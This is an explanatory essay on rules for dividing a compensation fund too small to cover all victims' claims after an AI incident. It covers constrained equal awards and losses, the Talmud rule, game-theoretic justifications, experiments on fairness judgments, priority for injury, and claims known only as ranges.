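The main argument for CEA is that small claims deserve full payment. A claim counts as small if the fund could pay everybody once every larger claim was reduced to the same size. With a fund of 150, A's claim of 30 qualifies because three claims of 30 add up to 90. B's claim of 70 doesn't, because claims of 30, 70 and 70 add up to 170. As Thomson reports, Carmen Herrero and Antonio Villar proved that CEA is the only rule that always pays such small claims in full and satisfies composition down. The argument is persuasive if one thinks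 A should not suffer because others lost more, but less so to C, who bears most of the shortfall.

CEL has a matching theorem, because duality turns every result about CEA into one about CEL. Under CEL, the smallest claims get nothing in a severe shortage. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues compare this priority for large claims to medical triage, where doctors treat a life-threatening injury before a mild one. The comparison works only if a larger claim means a more serious need.

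A second argument for CEL is that it gives the same awards even if the administrator first pays each claimant whatever would be left after paying the other two in full. With a fund of 150, that is nothing for A, 10 for B and 50 for C. The remaining 90 is then divided among the unpaid claims of 30, 60 and 60. CEL subtracts 20 from each of these claims, which brings the total awards to 10, 50 and 90, the same as in one step. The proportional rule gives 18, 46 and 86 in two steps but 21.4, 50 and 78.6 in one.

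I expect the zero awards to be CEL's biggest practical problem in a fund with many claimants, because a few very large losses could leave thousands of small firms with no compensation.

### Combining equal and proportional shares

An administrator who wants to protect small claims without giving up proportionality can combine the two. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues propose a family of rules that pays everyone a fixed baseline, L, or their whole claim if it is smaller, and then divides the remaining money in proportion to the unpaid claims. If m = min(c, L) is a claimant's baseline payment and M is the total of these payments, the award is

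x = m + (c − m) × (E − M)/(T − M).

With a fund of 150 and a baseline of 20, the first step costs 60 and leaves 90. The unpaid claims of 10, 50 and 90 total 150, so the remaining 90 covers 60 percent of each. The final awards are 26, 50 and 74. A baseline of zero gives the proportional rule. Raising the baseline makes the awards more equal until it reaches 60, where the first step uses the whole fund and the result is CEA.

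Only this family of rules both guarantees every claimant at least the baseline or their whole claim and prevents claimants above the baseline from increasing their combined award by shifting claims among themselves. Unlike the rule that uses the smallest claim as its baseline, these rules are consistent, because L stays the same when a claimant leaves. They're also easy to explain, because the administrator can publish a baseline and a percentage that let each claimant work out their own award.

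A corresponding family of rules lies between the proportional rule and constrained equal losses (CEL). Each rule subtracts a fixed amount from every claim, like an insurance deductible, and divides the fund in proportion to what is left. With a fund of 90 and a deductible of 20, the awards are 6, 30 and 54.

The fund has to be able to afford the baseline for every victim, which may be hard to judge before they have all come forward. A fund of 90 can pay A, B and C a baseline of 20 each and have 30 left to divide proportionally. If two more victims with claims of at least 20 appear, the fund can pay each of the five only 18, leaving nothing for the proportional step.

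## What does the Talmud rule do, and why does game theory single it out?

The Talmud rule applies constrained equal awards (CEA) to half-claims when the fund is less than half of the total claims, and switches to constrained equal losses (CEL) once the fund reaches that point. Both parts follow from a single, simple idea about how two people should settle a dispute.

### The contested garment

In the Talmud's garment case, one person claims the whole garment and the other claims half. The Mishnah, the legal text that the rest of the Talmud comments on, awards three quarters to the first and one quarter to the second. Rashi, an eleventh-century commentator, explained that the second person concedes half the garment by not claiming it. Only the other half is in dispute, and the two split it equally. Proportional division would give them two thirds and one third.

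The same steps work for money. If two claimants share a fund E, each concedes whatever E exceeds their own claim by, or nothing if their claim is larger than E. Writing (y)₊ for y when it is positive and for zero otherwise, the first claimant's award is

x₁ = (E − c₂)₊ + ½[E − (E − c₁)₊ − (E − c₂)₊].

*Game Theory in the Talmud* (Aumann, 2002) describes an inheritance case in which a boy's paternity was uncertain. A man died childless, his brother married the widow at once, and eight months later she had a son who could have been either man's. After both brothers and then their father had died, the boy claimed half of his grandfather's estate as the first brother's only child. The second brother's two other sons replied that he was their brother and should get a third. They therefore conceded a third to him, he conceded half to them, and the two sides split the remaining sixth.

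The boy received 41⅔ percent of the estate, halfway between a third and a half. This is also his average share if the two accounts of his birth are equally likely. The method resolves a factual doubt here, but it does not adjust for evidence that makes one account more likely than the other.

### The three widows

The Mishnah also discusses a man who promised his three wives 100, 200 and 300 in their marriage contracts and died with too little to pay them. It gives the following awards, which scholars attribute to Rabbi Nathan.

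| Estate | Widow owed 100 | Widow owed 200 | Widow owed 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 33⅓ |
| 200 | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| 300 | 50 | 100 | 150 |

The first row is an equal division, the last is proportional, and the middle row is neither. No obvious principle connects the three. Alfasi, an eleventh-century authority, wrote that earlier scholars had discussed the passage at length without making sense of it. One modern scholar suspected copying errors.

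Aumann and Maschler found that the contested garment rule explains every row when applied to two widows at a time. With an estate of 200, the first two widows receive 125 between them. The first claims 100 and so concedes 25, while the second claims more than 125 and concedes nothing. The second gets the conceded 25 and they split the other 100 equally, which gives them 50 and 75, as in the table. The same calculation matches the table for every pair in all three rows.

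They then proved that for any fund and any list of claims, exactly one division passes this test for every pair. The Talmud rule selects that division.

### The rule in full

If T is the total of all claims, the Talmud rule pays each claimant

- x = min(c/2, λ) when E is at most T/2
- x = max(c/2, c − μ) when E is at least T/2

where λ or μ makes the awards add up to E. In the example, A claims 30, B claims 70 and C claims 110 (all in millions of dollars), so the rule switches at a fund of 105.

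With a fund of 90, the clerk applies CEA to the half-claims of 15, 35 and 55. An equal split would give each victim 30, but A's award is capped at 15. That leaves 75 for B and C, or 37.5 each, but B's award is capped at 35. C receives the remaining 40, so the awards are 15, 35 and 40.

With a fund of 150, everyone first gets half of their claim, which uses 105. That leaves 45 in the fund and unpaid claims of 15, 35 and 55. The clerk divides the 45 by CEL. Sharing the shortfall of 60 equally would take 20 from each person, but A has only 15 left to lose. A therefore loses 15, B and C lose 22.5 each, and the final awards are 15 for A, 47.5 for B and 87.5 for C.

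The check for B and C starts with the 135 they hold between them. B claims 70 and concedes 65 to C, while C claims 110 and concedes 25 to B. They split the remaining 45 equally, which gives B 25 + 22.5 = 47.5 and C 65 + 22.5 = 87.5. The proportional awards of 21.4, 50 and 78.6 fail the test because A and B would hold 71.4 between them, and the contested garment rule would give A only 15.7 of it rather than 21.4.

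| Part of the fund | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| First 45 | A, B and C equally |
| 45 to 85 | B and C equally |
| 85 to 125 | C alone |
| 125 to 165 | B and C equally |
| 165 to 210 | A, B and C equally |

Under the Talmud rule, A receives 15 from any fund between 45 and 165. Compared with proportional payment, it gives A slightly more from the fund of 90 and considerably less from the fund of 150.

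Aumann illustrates the proof with an idea from Marek Kaminski. Each claimant has a glass vessel with an upper and a lower chamber joined by a thin neck, and each chamber holds half of the claim. All the vessels are equally tall, so a smaller claim has a longer neck. A thin tube connects the vessels at the bottom, so when the fund is poured in as a liquid, it rises to the same level in all of them. At a common level, every pair of vessels holds the contested-garment division of its combined liquid. In any other division of the fund, at least two vessels would be at different levels, and that pair would not hold the contested-garment division.

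The rule also has a more direct source in the Jerusalem Talmud, where a rabbi named Samuel suggests that the second and third widows join forces against the first. In the example, B and C would pool their claims into a single claim of 180. With a fund of 150, A concedes 120 and splits the other 30 equally with them, so A gets 15. B and C then divide their 135 by the same method and again get 47.5 and 87.5. Pooling works for funds from 45 to 165. Below 45, it would give A more than B or C, despite A's smaller claim, so Aumann and Maschler use equal awards there. Above 165, they use equal losses for a similar reason.

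### The bankruptcy game

According to the textbook chapter *Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud*, Aumann and Maschler first turned the three estates into games and tried the standard solutions from game theory. To their surprise, one of these, the nucleolus, matched the Mishnah's numbers. David Schmeidler invented the nucleolus only in 1969, so Rabbi Nathan must have had another reason for dividing the estates this way. Aumann and Maschler then looked for a simpler explanation and arrived at the contested garment rule, applied to pairs of widows.

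The game assigns each group of claimants a worth, v, which is the amount the group could get without a dispute. This is what remains of the fund after everyone outside the group receives their full claim, or zero if nothing remains. With a fund of 150, the worth of B and C together is 120, because A's full claim is 30. The worth of A alone is zero, because B and C together claim 180, more than the whole fund.

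Under any proposed division, a group's surplus is its members' combined award minus the group's worth. A group with a smaller surplus has a stronger complaint.

| Group | Worth | Award under the Talmud rule | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| B | 10 | 47.5 | 37.5 |
| C | 50 | 87.5 | 37.5 |
| A and B | 40 | 62.5 | 22.5 |
| A and C | 80 | 102.5 | 22.5 |
| B and C | 120 | 135 | 15 |
| A, B and C | 150 | 150 | 0 |

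The nucleolus is the division that makes the smallest surplus as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. The group of all three doesn't affect the choice, since its surplus is always zero.

If A receives a, then A's surplus is a, and the combined surplus of B and C is (150 − a) − 120 = 30 − a. The smaller of these two amounts is largest when a = 15. If B then receives b, the surplus of A and B is b − 25 and that of A and C is 70 − b. These are equal when b = 47.5, which leaves 87.5 for C. The Talmud rule gives the same division.

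The nucleolus matches the Talmud rule's division for any number of claimants. In a game between two people, the nucleolus gives each of them what they could get alone and splits the rest equally. In a bankruptcy game, a claimant can get alone what the other concedes, so the nucleolus for two claimants is the contested-garment division. Aumann and Maschler show that when the other claimants leave with their awards, the remaining two face a bankruptcy game over the money that is left. Under the nucleolus, every pair therefore splits its combined award by the contested-garment rule, and the Talmud rule's division is the only one with this property.

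The theorem doesn't prove that the Talmud rule is fair. The nucleolus treats a surplus of 15 for A as equal to a surplus of 15 that B and C have to share. If the surplus were measured per member instead, the same procedure would give 10, 50 and 90, which are the CEL awards. The worths are also somewhat artificial for accident victims, because the administrator decides what everyone gets, and B and C can't take 120 from the fund on their own.

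### The random-arrival rule

Another well-known solution in game theory, the Shapley value, gives each claimant the average amount they add to the group's worth when claimants join one at a time, taken over every possible order. In a bankruptcy game, it gives the same awards as O'Neill's random-arrival rule, which averages what each claimant would receive if claimants reached the fund in a random order and each took their full claim, or whatever was left.

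| Order of arrival | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| A, C, B | 30 | 10 | 110 |
| B, A, C | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 70 | 80 |
| C, A, B | 30 | 10 | 110 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 40 | 110 |
| Average | 20 | 45 | 85 |

Averaging over all the races treats claimants with equal claims equally, though nobody would want to run a real fund as a race. For two claimants, the average always gives the same division as the contested garment rule. With three it can differ, and it isn't consistent. Suppose B takes 45 from the fund of 150 and leaves A and C to share the remaining 105. If A goes first, A gets 30 and C gets 75. If C goes first, A gets 0 and C gets 105. Their averages are now 15 and 90, so A gets 5 less because B left. The case for the Talmud rule over random arrival therefore depends on how much one cares that divisions in smaller groups agree with those in larger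 ones.

The number of possible orders also grows very quickly, exceeding two quintillion for just twenty claimants. Yamazaki and Matsui (2025), in *On Computing the Shapley Value in Bankruptcy Games*, prove that even deciding whether one claimant's award is below a certain amount is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. They also show that sampling random orders gives good estimates of the awards, so a fund could still use the rule. But an administrator might find it awkward to tell victims that their awards are estimates, whereas the Talmud rule's awards can be calculated exactly from a sorted list of claims.

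### Claims larger than the fund

The Talmud rule and the random-arrival rule both come from the bankruptcy game, but the proportional rule does not. *Bankruptcy games* (Curiel, Maschler and Tijs, 1987) gives the exact condition for a rule to come from the game. As Branzei and colleagues state it, the rule must give the same awards after any claim larger than the fund, E, is cut to E.

One half of the proof is that cutting a claim larger than the fund E down to E never changes the game. If an outsider claims at least E, a group is worth nothing whether that claim is E or ten times E. The other half is that one can recover the reduced claims from the game. With a fund of 150, everyone together is worth 150 and B and C together are worth 120, so A's claim must be 150 − 120 = 30. With a fund of 90, the same subtraction gives 90 for C, although C lost 110. The game contains no information about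 the other 20, so no rule based only on the game can take that amount into account.

Aumann and Maschler suggest that the part of a claim that exceeds the fund or estate might reasonably be irrelevant because "you cannot get more than there is". This makes sense for a garment, since nobody can own more than all of it, but it's less convincing for damages, because a victim's loss stays the same however low a legislature sets the cap.

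Suppose three victims have losses of 100, 500 and 1,000 and the fund holds 90. Any rule that comes from the game and treats equal claims equally must pay them 30 each, because the game ignores the part of each claim that exceeds the fund. The first victim recovers 30 percent of their loss and the third recovers 3 percent. If most victims have losses larger than the whole fund, ignoring the excess removes nearly all the information about who suffered more.

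The condition is easier to defend when there is one enormous claim. Suppose a thousand firms lose 0.1 each, one company loses 1,000, and the fund is still 90. Under the proportional rule, the thousand firms would share about 8. If the administrator first cut the company's claim to 90, they would share about 47. Assessors could also stop measuring the company's loss once they knew it was above 90, which may save a lot of time if the exact figure is hard to determine.

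The 1987 paper also proposes an adjusted proportional rule that meets the condition. The administrator first pays each claimant their own worth in the game, then caps each remaining claim at the amount left in the fund and divides that amount in proportion to the capped claims. With a fund of 150, the awards are 18, 46 and 86, and with 90 they are about 14.2, 33.2 and 42.6. The rule keeps awards fairly close to proportional while limiting the effect of a very large claim, but unlike the Talmud rule it isn't consistent.

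### Objections from the text and from practice

The Mishnah's table is weak evidence for the upper half of the rule. The widows' claims total 600, and none of the three estates is more than half of that. Piniles, a nineteenth-century scholar, proposed a rule that gives the same three rows but divides money above the halfway point differently. Thomson describes it as CEA applied twice to the half-claims. With a fund of 150, his rule would give everyone half of their claim and then another 15, for awards of 30, 50 and 70. A would receive twice as much as under the Talmud rule.

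Aumann and Maschler reply that Piniles's rule doesn't fit the garment case, where it gives the two claimants five eighths and three eighths. This is a good argument if Rabbi Nathan meant the two passages to follow one principle. Hai Gaon, a tenth-century authority, suggested a connection between them, although according to the textbook chapter he later retracted it.

The garment case can also be extended to larger groups in more than one way. Abraham and Avraham-Re'em consider three people, two who claim a whole garment and one who claims half of it. All three claim that half, so splitting each part equally among its claimants would give the person who claims only half a sixth of the garment. The Talmud rule gives that person a quarter. The difference matters much less for separate losses, which rarely overlap.

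Later Jewish law mostly rejected Rabbi Nathan's division. Aumann lists Alfasi, Maimonides and nearly all the other major codifiers as ruling differently, and for the estate of 200 they favoured equal payments. Modern practice hasn't adopted the rule either, and proportional payment remains the most common method. This doesn't show that the Talmud rule is unfair, but an administrator who chose it would have little precedent to rely on and would have to explain to A why its award stays at 15 while the fund grows from 45 to 165.

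The Talmud rule also has a problem when the fund's size changes. Moreno-Ternero and Villar (2006), in *The TAL-family of rules for bankruptcy problems*, prove that it satisfies neither composition up nor composition down. Suppose an administrator pays out 90 and later receives another 60. The first payments are 15, 35 and 40, which leaves unpaid claims of 15, 35 and 70. The new 60 is half the total still unpaid, so the Talmud rule gives each victim half of their unpaid claim, bringing the totals to 22.5, 52.5 and 75. Dividing 150 from the start would have given 15, 47.5 and 87.5.

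The discrepancy is larger if the fund shrinks. If the administrator announces awards from a fund of 150, discovers that only 90 is available, and applies the rule to the announced awards as if they were the claims, the result is 7.5, 23.75 and 58.75. Applying the rule to the original claims gives 15, 35 and 40.

If money arrives in stages, the administrator can keep the original claims, recalculate the awards for all the money received so far, and pay each claimant the difference. No award falls when the fund grows, so nobody would have to return money. But the fund's governing document should state this method in advance, because C would prefer it and A would prefer to divide each new sum separately.

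### Why switch at half?

Aumann and Maschler defend the switch with the Talmudic principle that "more than half is like the whole". Under the dietary laws, for example, a slaughter is valid if it cuts through more than half of the animal's windpipe and foodpipe. Similarly, they argue, creditors who recover more than half of a debt think about what they are missing, while those who recover less write the debt off and are glad of whatever they get. Aumann and Maschler also think it unjust for one creditor to recover most of a claim while another loses most of theirs. The Talmud rule prevents this by giving either every creditor at most half of their claim or every creditor at least half.

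The psychology seems doubtful for accident victims. A firm that has recovered 40 percent of its repair costs still has to pay the other 60 percent, and it may not feel glad. But the switch doesn't depend on psychology, because it follows from splitting the contested amount equally between every pair of claimants. The awards also don't jump at the switch, since both formulas pay 15, 35 and 55 when the fund is 105.

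Moreno-Ternero and Villar's TAL-family generalizes the Talmud rule by letting the switch occur at any fraction θ of the total claims T, with θ between 0 and 1, instead of at half. When the fund E is at most θT, each award is min(θc, λ), so nobody receives more than the fraction θ of their claim. When E is at least θT, each award is max(θc, c − μ), so nobody receives less than that fraction.

| θ | Fund of 150 (A, B, C) | Fund of 90 (A, B, C) |
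|---|---|---|
| 0 (CEL) | 10, 50, 90 | 0, 25, 65 |
| 1/3 | 10, 50, 90 | 10, 23.3, 56.7 |
| 1/2 (Talmud rule) | 15, 47.5, 87.5 | 15, 35, 40 |
| 2/3 | 20, 46.7, 83.3 | 20, 35, 35 |
| 1 (CEA) | 30, 60, 60 | 30, 30, 30 |

A higher θ never makes the awards less equal. Every rule in the family is consistent, and the dual of the rule for θ is the rule for 1 − θ, so only the Talmud rule, at θ = 1/2, is self-dual. The proportional rule isn't in the family, because the θ that gives proportional awards is E/T, which changes with the fund and the claims.

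The family also provides a better argument for switching at half. Rules with θ of at least 1/2 ignore any part of a claim above the fund, so only these can be derived from the bankruptcy game. Rules with θ of at most 1/2 give the same result if the administrator pays out the uncontested money first. The Talmud rule, with θ equal to 1/2, is the only one in the family that does both. Anyone who wants both properties therefore has to accept the switch at half, but there is no reason to ignore the part of a claim above the fund if you think large losses should count in full.

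Other values of θ may suit other purposes. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* recommends a θ that depends on the number of claimants, to encourage honest claims. A legislature more concerned with victims who have small claims could choose a high θ, because each claimant receives at least the smaller of θc and an equal share of the fund. With θ at 2/3, A would receive 20 from either fund.

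## Which division do people judge fair, and should injury come before property?

Theorems can narrow the choice of rule, but they can't settle which division is fair. Economists have studied people's intuitions by asking them to divide a sum too small to cover every claim. Most people choose proportional payment, though support drops when some claimants could end up with too little to live on. None of the experiments involved accident victims, so whether the results apply to them depends on why people favour proportional payment.

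### What outsiders choose

In *Fairness in bankruptcy situations* (Cappelen, Luttens and colleagues, 2015), 109 students at a Norwegian business school spent 31 short rounds on tasks such as adding numbers. Each time they met the target, they earned a claim of 15 kroner, about 2.50 dollars, on one of five imaginary firms. Some firms then went bankrupt, with enough money to pay 35, 50 or 65 percent of the claims. The students divided the money between two claimants at a time, in bankruptcies where they had no claim of their own, and their decisions determined what the claimants took home.

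From 426 decisions, Cappelen and colleagues estimate that 85 percent of the arbitrators favoured the proportional rule, 12 percent constrained equal losses (CEL) and 3 percent constrained equal awards (CEA). They found no sign that anyone followed the Talmud rule. Their statistical model treats departures from the three rules as noise, and there was a lot of it. In 11 percent of decisions, a claimant received more than their claim. A few arbitrators gave everything to the person with the smaller claim, and some said they did so out of sympathy. The model counts these choices as error, though they may have reflected sincere views of what was fair.

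In *Dividing justly in bargaining problems with claims*, Gächter and Riedl (2006) asked 59 students in Vienna how a neutral arbitrator would divide a budget between two people after it had shrunk from 2,490 to 2,050. The two had previously received different amounts because one had performed better.

When the old payments were 1,640 and 850, 18 of 30 answers were closest to the proportional division, 6 to CEL and 4 to CEA. When they were 1,980 and 510, 14 of 29 answers were closest to the proportional division, 7 to CEA and 4 to CEL. Another group of students read descriptions of the rules and ranked them, and 46 of 60 put the proportional rule first. The rule therefore had more support when people read a description of it than when they had to come up with a division themselves.

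### How the story changes the answer

In *On the Adjudication of Conflicting Claims*, Herrero, Moreno-Ternero and Ponti (2009) gave 164 Spanish students six different stories, each with claims of 49, 46 and 5 on a fund of 20. CEA would pay 7.5, 7.5 and 5; the proportional rule would pay 9.8, 9.2 and 1; and CEL would pay 11.5, 8.5 and 0. The table shows the percentage of students who chose each rule.

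| Who the claimants are | CEA | Proportional | CEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depositors in a failed bank | 6 | 89 | 5 |
| Shareholders in the bank | 6 | 68 | 26 |
| Charities the bank had agreed to fund | 12 | 46 | 42 |
| Creditors of someone who has died | 15 | 75 | 10 |
| Sons whose father promised them money | 38 | 61 | 1 |
| Taxpayers sharing a tax bill | 11 | 56 | 33 |

The proportional rule came first every time, but its lead over CEL almost disappeared for the charities. In that story, the bank had promised more to charities with greater social value, so a larger claim also meant a more important cause. Equal awards did best among the sons, which Herrero and colleagues think may reflect the Spanish tradition of dividing much of an inheritance equally. (Their discussion gives slightly different percentages for a few of these results.)

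The most detailed evidence on need comes from Bosmans and Schokkaert (2009), in *Equality preference in the claims problem*. They gave 548 students in Belgium and Germany nine problems, each with three claims totalling 6,000 euros a month against a fund of 4,500, 3,000 or 1,500 euros. About half the students divided salaries among the owners of a firm, who also had other income. The rest divided pensions among retired people.

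Proportional division was the most popular option in all nine problems, for both owners and pensioners, but by a much smaller margin for pensioners. With claims of 500, 2,000 and 3,500 and a fund of 3,000, 70 percent of respondents chose proportional division for the owners and 44 percent chose it for the pensioners. A more equal division was preferred by 40 percent for the pensioners and 15 percent for the owners. Responses to the two versions differed most when many options left someone with less than 500 euros a month, which was close to the guaranteed minimum income in both countries. Bosmans and Schokkaert conclude that needs seem to override claims when awards are low.

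The students also disliked leaving anyone with nothing. At most 5 percent chose CEL when it gave the smallest claimant zero, but about 30 percent chose it in one problem where it paid everyone a reasonable amount. This supports the worry that zero awards would make CEL hard to defend in a real fund. Students also wanted people with larger claims to receive at least somewhat more, which counted against CEA.

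Only 36 percent of students in the salary version and 19 percent in the pension version used the proportional rule throughout. Almost all the others followed no single rule, and many of them made awards more equal as the fund shrank. A fixed baseline payment followed by proportional shares, as Bandyopadhyay and colleagues propose, also makes awards more equal as the fund shrinks, because the baseline takes up a larger share of a smaller fund. It might therefore match people's judgments better than any of the three simple rules, but these experiments didn't test it.

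### Bargaining gives different results

If victims negotiate a division, the result may differ from what outsiders consider fair. Gächter and Riedl also had 40 pairs of students bargain for real money. The student who did better in a general knowledge quiz earned the larger claim. In most cases the budget then shrank, and the pair had 15 minutes to agree on a new division or both would get nothing.

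When the claims were 1,640 and 850, the quiz winners settled for an average of 57 percent of the money, while the outsiders had thought 65 percent fair. When the claims were 1,980 and 510, the winners settled for an average of 59 percent, while the outsiders had thought 75 percent fair. An equal split was an obvious settlement because both bargainers would lose everything without a deal, yet nine pairs failed to agree. The claims did have some effect, since every agreement in a control group without claims was an equal split.

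*Whose impartiality?* (Aguiar, Becker and Miller, 2010) found that observers with no stake proposed significantly more equal divisions than people who had a stake but didn't know which position they would occupy, so having a stake does not always make people more egalitarian.

The procedure can matter more than anyone's idea of fairness. Herrero and colleagues had 300 students play three games in which one claimant could force the division they preferred. At least 96 percent of groups ended up with the division the game was designed to produce, which was constrained equal awards (CEA) in one game, proportional in another and constrained equal losses (CEL) in the third. In a fourth game, students were paid properly only if they chose the same rule as most of their group. By the last ten rounds, 89 percent of groups agreed on the proportional rule when they had heard a story about a bankruptcy,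 and 66 percent did without one. The proportional division was also a natural compromise, since it was the middle claimant's favourite and the second choice of the other two, and this may explain some of the agreement.

### How far this applies to victims

The participants in these studies all knew the exact size of each claim, unlike many victims of an AI incident. Gantner and Kerschbamer (2016), in *Fairness and efficiency in a subjective claims problem*, come closer to the victims' situation by studying groups of three who disagree about their fair shares. But their participants were dividing something they had produced together, and nobody had harmed them.

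How the claims arose may matter even more. Gächter and Riedl link the popularity of proportional division to the idea that people deserve rewards in line with their performance, but accident victims don't earn their losses through performance. Merit can't fully explain the preference for proportional division, though, because 61 percent of the Spanish students chose it for sons who had apparently done nothing to earn their father's promises.

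None of these studies asked people to choose between an injured person and someone with damaged property. The nearest evidence is a 2001 questionnaire on health care by Cuadras-Morató and two co-authors. According to Herrero and colleagues, respondents slightly preferred CEL. People may be more willing to favour large claims when these represent serious medical needs, but a slight preference among students is weak evidence on which to base a compensation scheme.

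*Fair Like Us?* (2026) advises against using AI models as direct stand-ins for human judgments of fairness, which an administrator might otherwise do to fill the gap. The paper compares how models and humans judge divisions of items. Both rank standards of fairness in the same order, but the models are much stricter. Humans accepted a share that met only a relaxed standard about half the time, while most models accepted it far less often. The paper advises against the substitution partly because a model that always applies one strict rule can't represent a population whose members disagree.

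### Proportion and the size of the wrong

The moral argument for proportional payment is that whoever caused the harm owes each victim the full amount, so if the money runs out, paying everyone the same percentage leaves the same share of each debt unpaid. Cappelen and colleagues call the underlying idea neutrality, since the rule favours neither large nor small claims.

The size of a financial loss depends partly on how rich the victim was. Suppose a faulty AI agent empties two savings accounts, one containing $10,000 and the other $1 million, and the fund can pay 20 percent of each loss. The first victim gets $2,000 and may be unable to pay the rent, while the second gets $200,000.

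A defender of proportional division can reply that a compensation fund exists to repair a wrong, and that taxes and welfare are better ways to deal with earlier inequality. The richer victim also did lose 800,000 dollars. This reply is good when the fund can pay 90 percent of every claim, because everyone ends up close to where they started. It's much weaker at 10 percent, when the fund can't restore anyone to their earlier position but could still keep some people out of poverty.

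### Equal awards and subsistence

Equal awards give more weight to the first dollars a victim receives, which may pay for food, rent or a small firm's wages. Paying small claims in full also lets those claimants move on from the incident.

CEA works badly when the worst-off victim has the largest claim. Suppose 99 people each lose 10,000 dollars, another person is paralysed and needs care costing 5 million, and the fund holds 1 million. CEA pays everyone 10,000 dollars, which covers the whole loss for each of the 99 but only 0.2 percent of the paralysed person's care. The proportional rule would pay that person about 835,000 dollars and each of the others about 1,700.

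One could answer this by using equal payments only to guarantee a minimum. If each victim received 2,000 dollars and the rest were divided proportionally, the paralysed person would receive about 693,000 dollars and the others about 3,100 each. This keeps most of the protection for the largest loss, but someone has to choose the minimum, and the right amount depends on what the victims can live on. It would also make sense to limit the minimum to people and perhaps very small firms.

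### Injury before property

Neither rule distinguishes between a dollar of medical costs and a dollar of damage to a warehouse. Some compensation laws do, and two main arguments support putting death and injury first. One is that an injured person may get worse without treatment, and a family that has lost a parent may have no income, whereas repairs to a building can often wait. The other is that owners can insure property for what it costs to replace, while few people have insurance that would cover a lifetime of care. If an insurer has already paid for the warehouse, the fund would be reimbursing a company that charged a premium to take the risk.

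The urgency argument mainly supports paying injured people sooner, which a fund could do without giving them a larger share in the end. A larger share is justified only if unpaid injury claims usually do more damage to people's lives than unpaid property claims of the same size. That seems right on average, but there are many exceptions. For example, a strict priority for injury would pay for a sprained wrist before the uninsured home of a family with nowhere else to live.

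The insurance argument may also be weaker after an AI incident than after a fire, because a business may have no cover for AI losses, while an injured person in a country with public health care may get free treatment. Administrators could check victims' actual insurance instead of guessing from the type of loss, and place insurers' claims for reimbursement behind the claims of uninsured victims. Insurers could fairly object that they would then charge more for cover, but unlike a single victim, they can spread a loss over many customers.

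The cost of giving injury claims priority depends on their size. Suppose the fund has $90 million and the three claims in the example are for $30 million, $70 million and $110 million. One claim comes from a group of injured people, and the other two are for property. The injury claim has priority, and any money left is divided in proportion to the unpaid claims.

| Treatment of injuries | A | B | C |
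|---|---|---|---|
| No priority | 12.9 | 30 | 47.1 |
| A is the injured group and comes first | 30 | 23.3 | 36.7 |
| C is the injured group and comes first | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| C is the injured group and has first call on half the fund | 8.2 | 19.1 | 62.7 |

Giving A priority reduces B's and C's awards by about a fifth, while giving C priority leaves A and B with nothing. The last row is a compromise that pays injuries first from only 45 of the 90, and C still receives a third more than it would without priority. A fund could also restrict priority to medical costs and lost income, so that large awards for pain and suffering don't use up everyone else's money. Some limit of this kind seems better than strict priority, because the moral arguments for priority apply to urgent and uninsured needs, not to every dollar of an injury claim.

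Strict priority also makes uncertainty worse for property owners. If C's injuries could cost anywhere from 60 to 160, A and B would share 30 if the cost were 60 and get nothing if it were 90 or more. The administrator couldn't safely pay them anything until doctors knew much more about C's injuries, which could take years. If injuries had priority for only half the fund, C would use up that half even at a cost of 60, so the administrator would know from the start that the remaining 45 would be divided among all three.

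## How can a fund be divided when each loss is known only as a range?

If an administrator must wait for an exact figure for every loss, one uncertain claim can delay payment to everyone. Theorists have found several ways to divide a fund using only the lower and upper bounds of each loss. An administrator can replace each range with a single figure, calculate a range of possible awards, or first pay each victim the lower bound of their loss and then share whatever remains.

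In the example, A lost between $20 million and $40 million, B between $40 million and $100 million, and C between $60 million and $160 million. The low ends of these ranges total $120 million, which the $150 million fund can cover but the $90 million fund cannot.

### Replacing the range with one figure

In 2004 Brânzei, Dimitrov and colleagues, in *How to Cope with Division Problems under Interval Uncertainty of Claims?*, proposed choosing a compromise claim somewhere between each floor and ceiling, in the same way for every claimant, and then applying an ordinary division rule. The simplest way to do this is to choose a weight α between 0 and 1 and set

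compromise claim = α × ceiling + (1 − α) × floor.

A weight of one half gives the midpoints, 30, 70 and 110. The table shows how the awards from the fund of 150 depend on the weight.

| Weight on the ceiling | Compromise claims (A, B, C) | Proportional rule | Talmud rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 25, 55, 85 | 22.7, 50, 77.3 | 20, 50, 80 |
| 1/2 | 30, 70, 110 | 21.4, 50, 78.6 | 15, 47.5, 87.5 |
| 3/4 | 35, 85, 135 | 20.6, 50, 79.4 | 17.5, 42.5, 90 |
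| 1 | 40, 100, 160 | 20, 50, 80 | 20, 50, 80 |

Applied to the midpoints of the ranges, the Talmud rule gives A only 15, although A certainly lost at least 20 and the fund has enough to pay everyone's certain losses. If all three losses turn out to be at the bottom of their ranges, A will have received 5 too little, B 7.5 too much and C 27.5 too much. This happens because the rule treats a claim that could be anywhere from 20 to 40 the same as a known claim of 30.

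Li, Li and Zheng (2021), in *Division Schemes Under Uncertainty of Claims*, note that the 2004 method was meant only for funds smaller than the total of the floors, which excludes the fund of 150. With the fund of 90, the administrator can't promise everyone their floor anyway, so A has less reason to complain about an award of 15. But overpayment is still possible, because constrained equal losses (CEL) at the midpoints gives C 65 from the fund of 90, and C may have lost only 60.

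The method is easy to explain and can be combined with any rule, but choosing the weight is difficult. Under the proportional rule, the choice hardly matters here because the three ceilings are all between 2 and 2.7 times their floors. It would matter much more if A's range were 0 to 60. The midpoint would still be 30, but A's proportional award from the fund of 90 could range from zero, with all the weight on the floors, to 16.9, with all the weight on the ceilings.

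In *Fair Bankruptcy Solutions Under Interval Uncertainty*, Pham, Kosheleva and Kreinovich argue that fairness requires the proportional form of this method. They prove that paying in proportion to compromise claims, with the same weight for everyone, is the only way to meet three conditions. A claimant whose floor and ceiling are both at least as high as someone else's must receive at least as much. Two claimants who merge their claims must receive the same total as before. Small changes in the ranges must not cause sudden jumps in the awards.

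The proof cuts the claims into many small pieces. Some pieces are certain, and the others could be worth anything from zero to a small fixed amount. Pieces of the same kind must receive the same payment, and joining them together can't change the total. Each claimant therefore receives one rate for every dollar of their floor and another rate for every dollar between the floor and the ceiling:

award = a × floor + b × (ceiling − floor).

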